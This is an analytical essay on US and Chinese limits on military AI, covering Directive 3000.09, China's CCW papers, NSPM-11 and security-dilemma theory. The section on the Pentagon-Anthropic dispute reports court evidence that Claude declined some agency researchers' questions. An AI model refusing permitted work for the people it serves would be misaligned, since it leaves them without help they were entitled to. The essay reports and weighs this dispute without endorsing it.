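# US-China competition over military AI red lines and the risk of escalation from poor intelligence

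## The limits each country has set on military AI

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, including drones, air defences, and software that sorts intelligence and picks out targets. Both governments have declared limits on military AI and said publicly that humans must stay in control. A red line is a use of military AI that a state has said, alone or with others, should not happen. The usual example is letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. Each government fears that the other will cross such a line in secret, or suddenly in a crisis. How reasonable that fear is depends first on the limits themselves, which are looser than most public statements suggest.

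The American firm Anduril sells two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who watches and can step in. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, the company's chief executive described a tighter arrangement in a 2023 interview, in which the operator must decide whether to attack when the drone finds a possible target. So the drones could apparently find and attack targets alone, but their maker and users have chosen not to let them. That restriction seems to rest mostly on software and operating procedure. If so, changing these would remove it. The drones would look the same in satellite photographs and on radar, so a Chinese analyst could not see the change, and an American analyst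 would have the same problem with a similar Chinese drone.

### The main terms

The standard American definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. When a human is "in the loop," a person chooses each target or specific group of targets, and the weapon may then steer itself to them. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. When a human is "on the loop," the weapon starts the attack and a person can stop it.

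The directive counts weapons as autonomous even when a human is "on the loop", supervising them. People tend to use the word only for weapons that nobody supervises, and even the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates the Pentagon's definition with "human out of the loop".

AI decision support is software that analyses data and suggests targets or courses of action, leaving a person to act on the suggestion. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. A state can use AI in parts of that system far removed from the launch order, such as the software that processes early-warning data.

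American and Chinese leaders jointly use the phrase "human control", but neither side has defined it. Campaigners and some governments want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". American policy does not use either phrase as its standard.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is an internal order that the Defense Department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

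The word "appropriate" is deliberately broad. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper calling it "a flexible term" because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the requirement as people deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so they need not fire it themselves. A commander who studies an area, decides that a weapon suits it and sends that weapon to find its own targets could satisfy the rule.

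Many officials describe the policy as stricter than it is. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that people inside and outside the Pentagon keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. He ran the Pentagon office that handled the directive's 2023 update, so he is well placed to know, though he is also defending his own work. A year later, a defense official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be true in practice, but the directive does not require it, and a foreign government that thought it did would misjudge what the United States has promised.

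The directive constrains autonomous weapons mainly through its reviews. Before a weapon enters formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before it is fielded, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. They also check that its testing accounts for enemy attempts to fool it, that someone will monitor it in service, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

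The clauses on modes and modifications matter most for the Altius problem. A weapon needs senior review if it has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, if a modification makes it autonomous, or if it was already approved but its algorithms or intended targets have changed substantially. On paper, then, a software switch between modes does not avoid the review. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those without any mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, so its scope depends partly on how "intended" is read.

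The directive also has broader exceptions. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Formal development begins fairly late, which for a large programme means the budget milestone that follows early technology work. Laboratories can therefore build and test autonomous prototypes before any senior official has to sign off. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

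The US directive does not ban any weapon. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Critics agree that it bans nothing, and they object to that. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the ethical and security risks, and found no radical change from 2012. Its campaigner Mary Wareham told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". That is a little too strong, since a weapon that fails the reviews should not reach the troops. But the restraint concerns who must approve a weapon and on what evidence, so the United States would break its own rule by fielding an autonomous weapon without the signatures or a waiver.

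### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The memorandum also requires a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

The deadline passed without a public text. 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that the American government had still not published a new version as of late September. No report of a release had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public one. A revised directive could in principle exist unpublished, because the law requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain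 it, but the notice need not go to anyone else.

It is unclear what a new version might change, and the evidence is mixed. The memorandum's stated purpose includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, quoted that phrase with alarm in a letter to the Pentagon (Gallego, 2026), fearing that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into hitting American or allied forces. Horowitz, who wrote the current text, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on weapons that work reliably. At UN talks in September, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several safeguards from a draft, including human review of targets that AI had identified. 谭, citing the *Washington Post*, noted that the 2023 directive contains similar provisions. A government may reject safeguards in a treaty that it keeps in its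 own rules, so the American position at the talks is weak evidence about the rewrite.

### What China has declared

China has published no known counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that names officials and requires signatures. Accounts of its position have to rely on its papers and statements for diplomatic audiences, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

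In April 2018 the Chinese delegation told a CCW meeting that it wanted a short new protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Many campaigners welcomed the proposed ban on use, but states could still have designed, tested and built such weapons without breaking it.

China's December 2021 position paper on regulating military applications of AI is broader and vaguer than US policy. It urges all states, especially major powers, to be prudent and not to pursue absolute military advantage through AI. It also calls for weapon systems to stay under human control, with people able to halt them at any time. Read strictly, that last demand would rule out any weapon that flies beyond radio contact and cannot be called back. But the paper gives no definitions or procedures to support a strict reading.

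The working paper that China submitted to the CCW in 2022 is the most precise of the three. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones, and gives the unacceptable class five basic traits, which China had already set out in a 2018 paper:

- The weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
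- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

The paper is most naturally read as requiring a weapon to have all five traits. It cannot mean that one is enough, because the first trait alone would cover every lethal weapon. Hardly any weapon would have all five, since one that nobody can stop and that attacks without regard to target endangers its owner as much as the enemy, and it is difficult to think of an army that would order one. The paper leaves the list open, but adding another required trait would make the class smaller.

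Critics of the paper sometimes understate how strict the requirements for the acceptable class are. Weapons in this class may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war. The paper does not address the large space between the two classes, where some of the most likely weapons fall.

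### Three systems under the two rules

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If an operator picks the target, or a specific group of targets such as a particular formation of tanks, the American rule treats the drone as semi-autonomous and requires no senior review. A drone that looks for any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific group, so it needs both reviews. The boundary is less clear in practice. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks.

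Israel's Harpy has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s without an operator choosing each target, and China bought some that decade. It is arguably autonomous under the American definition, so a new weapon like it would need approval. Under China's 2022 paper, it is not unacceptable, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. The paper counts a weapon as acceptable only if someone can call it off at any time, so a version flying without a radio link would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

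Automated air defences raise less dispute. Missiles can arrive too fast and in numbers too great for a person to approve each shot, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that dozens of militaries already use autonomous missile defences with broad acceptance. The directive exempts them from senior review if an operator supervises, the targets are equipment and not people, and the system is defending an installation or vehicle against attacks that are urgent or overwhelming in number. It still requires testing and legal review. The exemption does not apply if the same launcher is unsupervised or used for an offensive ambush. China's paper would accept a defence that a person can suspend, and one that shoots only at incoming missiles seems unlikely to be indiscriminate.

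An AI that recommends targets falls almost entirely outside both rules. If it reads satellite images and intercepted messages and ranks targets for an officer, China's list does not cover it because it fires nothing. The US directive covers functions such as cuing and prioritising targets when they are part of a weapon, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, and a separate planning program would probably count as one of those. CSIS regards this as the directive's main defect. It argues in its report that the lethal decision happens in the software that now chooses what to strike and when, so the definition of an autonomous weapon should include that software. This is a good argument where the software can also order the strike. Where a person must still approve it, a wider definition would not help much by itself, because the problem is whether the officer has the time and information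 to reject a bad recommendation.

### Whose limit it is, and what it limits

The directive is a limit that the United States set alone and can withdraw. China's 2021 call for human control is also a unilateral declaration, though it is addressed to everyone. The joint statements, by Biden and Xi in 2024 on nuclear weapons and later by Trump and Xi, are political commitments between the two countries, not treaties. They can also be narrower than what a state has promised alone. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, while the statement with Xi covered only the decision itself.

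Other limits exist only as proposals. The ban China proposed in 2018 never became a protocol. The Senate's defense bill, as of June 2026, would forbid the American military to let AI decide on nuclear use and would require appropriate human judgment when AI helps plan attacks. According to NOTUS, the bill had not reached the floor and did not spell out what that judgment involves. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that in November the CCW states gave themselves two more years to work on rules that may turn out to be optional. A state that ignores a proposal has not violated a commitment, and much of the alarm about the other side crossing red lines concerns limits that nobody has yet agreed to.

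It is equally important whether a limit covers developing, fielding or using a weapon. The directive covers all three stages, starting from formal development, and forbids field commanders to modify a weapon so that it operates outside its approval. China's 2018 proposal covered only use. If a limit covers only use, a rival's photographs of a warehouse full of finished autonomous weapons would not be evidence of a breach.

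### What a rival may not know

An intelligence gap here means something one side does not know about the other's military AI. The gap can be about capability, intention or compliance, and good information about one does not fill gaps in the others.

Even open warfare does not always reveal a system's capabilities. Russia has used a drone called the V2U in Ukraine since early 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous. Just Security cites reports that it can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia coming closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. If analysts cannot settle how autonomous a weapon is when it is in daily use, they will struggle to judge a Chinese or American drone that has never seen combat.

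The United States and China have both left their intentions on lethal autonomous weapons conditional. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop these weapons if its competitors do. China's ban covers only use, which leaves its government free to prepare and decide later. Intentions can also change faster than hardware, as when an order with a 90-day deadline put the whole American rule in doubt.

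Even insiders can find it hard to tell whether a state is keeping to its own limits. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress now receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, along with notice of any waiver, but Beijing has no right to either. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always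 followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets are guidance and not part of the directive. China has no comparable public audit, and without a published review procedure outsiders do not know whose approval a weapon needs.

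## The argument that limits must not bind while a rival may break them

If a government cannot tell whether its rival is keeping to a limit, it may refuse any limit that could leave it behind. The Pentagon moved towards that position in April 2026, when it approved a revised joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to fire at. The manual is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg reviewed the text and reported in June that it has a new chapter on the future of targeting. In that chapter, the Pentagon says a human initiates each action in its current systems, and foresees systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

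A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in reply that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This does not contradict the manual, because the official was describing the present and the manual is about the future. But Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and the official did not explain which decisions count as critical. Supervised missile defences already select and shoot at incoming missiles, so the official's second claim is true only if "AI" excludes that older kind of automation.

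The sentence in the manual does not authorise any weapon, and a new autonomous weapon would still need the directive's reviews. The manual also says that commanders remain responsible for strikes in their area and that staffs should not rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It warns that AI in targeting raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision came out of several years of work, so some of it probably predates the Trump administration.

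The Pentagon's sentence about autonomous systems gives two reasons, that some attacks move too fast for a person to approve each shot and that adversaries are advancing in AI. The first would be true even if China kept every promise it has made, so no agreement on autonomous weapons would remove the need for automated defences. Only the second bears on whether limits should bind, because a limit that both sides kept would remove much of that worry. Officials usually offer the two reasons together, so the easy case for automated missile defence also lends support to weapons that hunt for targets by themselves.

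In this argument, crossing a red line means fielding or using a forbidden system, since neither government has promised to stop development.

### Whether the American documents name China

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for moving quickly in a January 9, 2026, AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably an AI does what people intend. He also ordered the creation of a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Read literally, the order could let the board waive Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth does not mention.

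The same strategy created the "any lawful use" rule. Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put those words into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the military use a company's model for anything the law allows, even if the company's own terms forbid it. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so the clause covers them. Hegseth wrote of staying ahead of "our adversaries" and never named China, but his reason for the clause itself was to stop suppliers' usage policies from limiting lawful military work.

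President Trump went further in June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. He wrote that "our competitors" had kept developing and deploying AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Hegseth had written of a race, but Trump claimed that rivals already ignored the standard. He gave no example and named no country. The evidence may be secret, since he also ordered a classified annex. Yet he told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including how other states use and govern it, which suggests that Washington wanted to know more than it did.

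Journalists and analysts have identified the unnamed rival as China. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) mentions "rivals like China", and the Council on Foreign Relations describes the memorandum as part of a wider effort to keep technological dominance over China. They are very likely right about the main target. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises superiority over "every adversary", a goal that would justify the same measures even if China kept all its commitments.

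NSPM-11 does require some human control over military AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is closer to a human on the loop than in the loop. The memorandum is much stricter with companies. No supplier may keep the ability to disable a system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

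The stated reasons for the Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters Hegseth announced on September 30, also do not include China. According to Army Times, he said that war was changing faster than the Pentagon could buy equipment, and pointed to Ukraine as proof that forces must adapt their drones quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Congress would have to pass a law to create a full combatant command, but the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

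The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission statement, which is about building cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Unmanned systems need not be autonomous, since a pilot can steer a drone by radio, and the mission statement doesn't specify how much control people will keep. Some supporters of a command also want firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command in June, in the same bill that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop such weapons.

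Trump has named China more readily in public remarks, though about AI in general. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports his warning that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte* quotes, in Spanish, a post in which he wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that whoever wins in AI wins.

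### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Until early 2026, Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was the only AI model the Pentagon had cleared for classified work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use.

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported the account that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave on a podcast in March. He cited China in a hypothetical case, in which the United States might have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and a human operator might be unable to tell what to shoot at. He told Pirate Wires that a defence partly based in space could not work without automation, because nobody can station people in orbit to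 aim it. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for drone swarms, but he turned both down, saying that "exceptions doesn't work" when nobody can predict 20 years of uses. If that is accurate, the two sides were fairly close on the cases they discussed but disagreed about who would decide the cases nobody had thought of yet.

Michael also had a worry that did not depend on China. He told Fortune (2026) that he had asked himself what would happen if Claude's safeguards caused a refusal in the middle of "the next fight like this one", with no other supplier to turn to.

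Anthropic replied that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It disputed parts of Michael's account. It said that it had never objected to a particular operation and that the military makes military decisions.

In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let the Pentagon shut the company out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains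 that the law in the California case concerns tampering by an "adversary", while the other covers tampering by "any person".

The appeals court did not require the government to show hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had declined to help an agency's researchers with some questions and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. That evidence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it had never objected to a particular operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the designation remained in force. Both rulings depended on the supplier's conduct and the wording of the laws, not on what China might do.

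### "Intelligentized warfare" and the Chinese version

Chinese strategists use the word "intelligentized" (智能化) for war in which AI shapes how forces sense, decide and strike. The term does not in itself mean war without human control. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a study of how AI changes the form of war, 贾 and 王 (2020) write that AI makes units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper. Forces can then fight as decentralised networks, which are more flexible and survive better, and they can observe, decide and act faster. 贾 and 王 expected this to strengthen the conventional deterrence of great powers without upsetting nuclear deterrence, and so to help keep a fragile balance.

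Later Chinese studies of the American military are more pessimistic. 刘 and 李 (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, predict that America's turn to AI will push other states to make matching changes, and advise China to watch closely and prepare. 丁 and 江 (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, fear that American military AI could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike, set off an arms race and make arsenals harder to assess. They recommend that China greatly improve its ability to fight intelligentized wars so that it can defend itself if necessary, while promoting international rules and seeking common ground with Washington. In September 2026, Jiang Tianjiao (江) of Fudan University also proposed explicit red lines for AI and nuclear weapons, The Straits Times reported.

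The most senior recent statement comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service. In an article published on September 13, 2026, in the magazine of China's internet regulator, he listed six risks that AI poses to China, the last of which was a fundamental change in the form of military struggle. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which Chen wrote that whoever uses algorithms to sense more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cited the American and Israeli war with Iran, where he said AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one through its work on intelligence, decisions and target recognition.

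Chen's view resembles Hegseth's claim that speed wins, but Chen does not argue for removing human control. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports mostly civilian remedies, such as a supervision platform, security reviews, new laws, and research on chips and software. Chen is a security minister and does not command the armed forces. The article is better evidence of how Beijing sees the rivalry than of what weapons it will build. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, said in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) that Beijing was approaching its AI talks with Washington "through a lens of rivalry" ("a través de un lente de rivalidad") and not as a shared humanitarian mission.

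The Chinese military drew a similar lesson from Iran. An official military commentary called it "inevitable" that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would embrace AI to gain an advantage in future wars, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Loosley (2026), *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*. A few weeks earlier, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin had condemned unrestricted military AI and warned against letting algorithms hold power over life and death. He was answering a reporter's question about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies and its use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, according to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. So the same war gave China a reason both to criticise American conduct and to acquire similar tools.

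In public, American officials say they may have to give up human control, while Chinese officials say China must not fall behind but still call for human control. An American sceptic would answer that China risks little by calling for a standard it has never defined, and China's published papers give this objection some support.

### The reasoning step by step

The argument is that a rival may cross a line without warning, and a state that has kept to the limit will then need time to catch up and may lose a war in the meantime. A rival that knows the other side could quickly reply in kind gains little by crossing and is less likely to try. On this view, a state should keep the ability to do whatever the limit forbids, and promise nothing unless it can check that the rival is keeping the same promise.

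A rival may cross the declared limits, since they are loose and a change of software can go unseen. But this is true of every rival at all times, so it doesn't show how much preparation is justified. To judge that, a government has to estimate how likely a violation is and how much the rival would gain from it. NSPM-11 contains no such estimate and treats the violation as a fact.

The claim about delay is also partly right. Drones that already recognise targets may need only new software to attack without approval, but commanders also need tests they trust, troops need training, and lawyers need to know how the weapon behaves. Trump allowed the Pentagon six months just to phase out Claude, a single supplier's model, and a new command will take about a year to begin operating. These delays are a much stronger reason to test early and train people than to send unsupervised weapons to the troops,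 since a state with good supervised weapons has already done most of the slow work.

The argument's deterrence step is in tension with its starting claim that neither side can see what the other's software will do. A capability can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. If Washington cannot tell whether a Chinese drone has an autonomous mode, Beijing cannot tell whether an American drone has one, or how well it would work. A government can announce its ability, as the Pentagon does when it promises superiority. Beijing might believe the announcement and hold back, or believe it and speed up its own efforts. The argument depends on Beijing holding back, but none of the official texts explains why that is more likely.

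Defenders can reasonably answer that a rival does not need to know the details, only to doubt that crossing a red line would bring a lasting advantage. Visible signs of strength, such as exercises, a four-star headquarters, and large numbers of drones, can create that doubt. This works better for general military strength than for one hidden feature. The argument also implies that supervised weapons may deter almost as well as unsupervised ones.

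A state can also build a capability without rejecting limits on it, though the argument's conclusion recommends both. China keeps building its capability while calling for limits. In 2024 the United States and China both stated that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, although neither can check whether the other complies. A state could promise not to use a kind of weapon unless its rival uses it first, which would leave it able to respond. But that promise would mean something only if each side could recognise the other's first use, which may be difficult when the evidence is inside the weapon.

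### Research as a hedge

Some people who make this argument want only research. They would build and test prototypes and learn how to defeat the rival's versions, without sending any to the troops. Michael's wish for a supplier that will "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real" fits this position, though he eventually wants more than research. Such research breaks neither country's declared limits, which allow laboratory experiments.

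The main objection is that the work does not stay in the laboratory, because an organisation that measures itself by how fast it fields systems will find it hard to stop at a prototype. Hegseth ordered the first demonstrations of his priority AI projects within six months and wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of release. One project aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years".

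Supporters can reply that a military that has never tested an autonomous weapon cannot know when such weapons fail, and will be worse at defending against them and at judging reports that the rival has a working one. This is the strongest of the three positions, provided that somebody with authority decides separately whether a prototype goes into service. The reviews in Directive 3000.09 now provide that decision, so the directive's overdue rewrite matters a great deal to this position.

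### Fielding in advance

A more demanding position is that troops must already have the weapons when the rival crosses the red line, perhaps with the autonomous modes switched off. The targeting manual's reference to adopting completely autonomous systems suggests this position, although "adopt" could also mean using them.

Critics mainly object that the weapons are unreliable. If Anthropic is right that current AI systems cannot be trusted in fully autonomous weapons, a state that fields them early may endanger civilians and its own soldiers while gaining little ability to respond to a rival. The danger grows in a crisis, when an order to change a setting is enough to remove human supervision from a weapon. Commanders who fear that the rival has already done so will be under pressure to give that order.

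The reply is that reliability varies with the task. Michael said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk, and gave the example of a laser protecting a base of sleeping soldiers from drones. Few people would object to that. The example is less relevant to a weapon that searches a town for vehicles, because civilians also drive vehicles. Some commanders who expect more autonomy accept the distinction. According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". The dispute between the Pentagon and its critics is then largely about who decides whether that confidence is justified, and on what evidence.

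### Using first

The boldest position is that a state should use such weapons before its rival does, because waiting for proof could mean losing. None of the American or Chinese officials quoted here openly recommends crossing an agreed line first, but the targeting manual could permit it. Its stated trigger is adversaries' "advances in AI", which a rival can make without fielding or using anything forbidden.

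The objection is that a state that breaks a limit first, because it fears its rival will, cannot justify itself by saying that its rival ended the limit. It has ended the limit itself, possibly because its intelligence was wrong. Its rival can then use the same reasoning, with better evidence. If the possibility of a breach is enough to release both sides, the limit never bound either of them.

Supporters can reply that the first hours of a war between the United States and China might decide it, so certainty that the rival had broken the limits would come too late. This holds for missile defences, but it does little to support the argument, because using them hardly counts as crossing a red line. For weapons that find targets on their own, whether the reply holds depends on how large an advantage the first user would gain, and nobody has fought a war between major powers that could show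 this.

The argument is weakest for nuclear weapons. If China let a machine decide on nuclear use, the United States would not need a machine of its own, because its existing forces could already strike back under human orders. Copying the Chinese system would add the risk of a mistake by an American machine to the risk of one by a Chinese machine. Anyone who favors matching China would have to show that a Chinese attack could kill or cut off everyone able to order a response, and that an automatic launch would be safer than protecting those people and their communications.

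## The argument that preparing for a breach helps to cause it

Seeing American strength could lead China to prepare for a breach, although American officials expect it to make China hold back. A Chinese planner who learns that the Pentagon is getting ready to field autonomous weapons has a new reason to get ready too. An American planner who notices this then has better evidence for the fear that prompted the American preparations. This can happen even if neither planner wants the limit to fail. Political scientists made this argument about battleships and nuclear bombers long before military AI. Here, crossing a red line means fielding a forbidden system, because a rival would feel it had to respond to that.

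### The security dilemma

In 1950, the American political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides the dilemma into four elements: no authority stands above states to protect them, they are unsure of each other's intentions, they compete to protect themselves, and all of them end up less secure. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees many of these features in the AI rivalry between China and the United States. Most of the evidence concerns export controls, investment screening and exclusive technology alliances, so it is better evidence of mutual suspicion than of either country building weapons in response.

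Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained the problem with a story about hunters. If they all stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit instead. For states, the stag is mutual disarmament, and the worst outcome is to be disarmed while the other side is armed. States also face problems that the hunters don't. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may not be tomorrow, and many of the steps a state takes to feel safer make its neighbours feel less safe.

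Game theorists call this the Stag Hunt. In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so if they play only once, both defect. Cooperation becomes possible if they expect to keep playing.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could tolerate small disturbances on the Continent because it was an island, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt that it had to react. The claim that a state which kept to a limit might lose a war before it could catch up is a claim about how much harm a rival's cheating would do. If the United States could absorb a Chinese breach for six months without losing anything vital, it would have much less reason to match the breach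 in advance.

The dilemma also eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Automated missile defences on a base come fairly close to meeting the second condition, but drones that search for targets do not, because a rival cannot see what their software allows. Governments' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the truth. Before 1914, most European decision makers thought that the next war would be short and that whoever moved first would gain a great advantage, so a crisis gave them a reason to attack first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. Hegseth's claim that speed wins and Chen Yixin's claim that better algorithms will bring the initiative rest on a similar assumption.

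The dilemma is worse when leaders do not realise that they are in it. A government that thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious will conclude that anyone who objects to its weapons must have hostile plans. Secretary of State Dean Acheson did this in 1949 when he suggested that only the guilty had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The officer who wrote it compared the outcomes if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and decided that Britain should build. He did not consider the case in which neither built. Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 has a similar gap, since it takes the rivals' breach for granted and leaves out the case in which both sides keep to the red lines.

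### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling studied a more dangerous version of the problem, in which each side fears that the other will strike first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether small fears on both sides could multiply into a large one even if both sides were rational. In the later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, which includes the paper as a chapter, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

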